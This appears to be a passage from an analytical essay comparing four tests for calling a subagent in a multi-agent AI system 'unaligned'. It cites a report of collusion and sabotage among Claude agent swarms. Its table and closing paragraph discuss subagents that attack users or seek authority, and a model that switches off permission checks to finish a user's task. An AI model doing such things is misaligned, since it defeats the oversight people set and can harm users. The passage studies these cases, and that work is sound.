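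Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) reports that agents cooperate well when they can treat each other as tools that take a clear request and return a clear result, but do worse with long-lived peers that have their own goals and no clear hierarchy. Experiments on swarms of Claude agents produced coordination failures, collusion and sabotage. An orchestrator with subagents is the tool-like arrangement, so it is probably the easier case, but that may change if subagents run for weeks and start dealing with one another directly.

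### Which tests count which findings

The four tests of whether a subagent is unaligned give conflicting answers for nearly all of these results. The table compares each agent with the user or the team it was supposed to serve.

| Finding | Same-goal test | Loss test | Growth test | Intent test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model keeps its own points and the team fails | Yes | Yes | Probably | No |
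| An agent misjudges what its role requires | Only if it wants something else | Only if that caused the failure | Probably | No |
| A hidden coordinator retreats into monologue | No evidence | No loss found | No evidence | No evidence |
| A subagent has a risky goal | Yes | If the orchestrator acts on it and harm follows | Yes | Depends on the goal |
| A model launches a subagent without permission checks | No | No | Possibly | No |

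The growth test classifies the most subagents as unaligned, because it also includes those that make honest mistakes, as in the stairs example. This is useful if "unaligned" is meant to cover subagents likely to cause accidents, but the test is too broad if the term is meant to cover only disloyal ones.

For the risky subagents, the intent test distinguishes goals that the same-goal test groups together. A subagent that attacks the user is working against them, while one that overlooks a danger is not, even though the user may lose the same files. A subagent that seeks authority falls somewhere in between, depending on why it wants authority and whether it is willing to take it from the user.

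The last row changes if we ask whether the model that launched the subagent is aligned with the people who set the permission checks. They wanted the checks on, and the model switched them off to get the user's work done. Under the intent test, the model could be aligned with the user but unaligned with those people, even if they and the user work for the same company.
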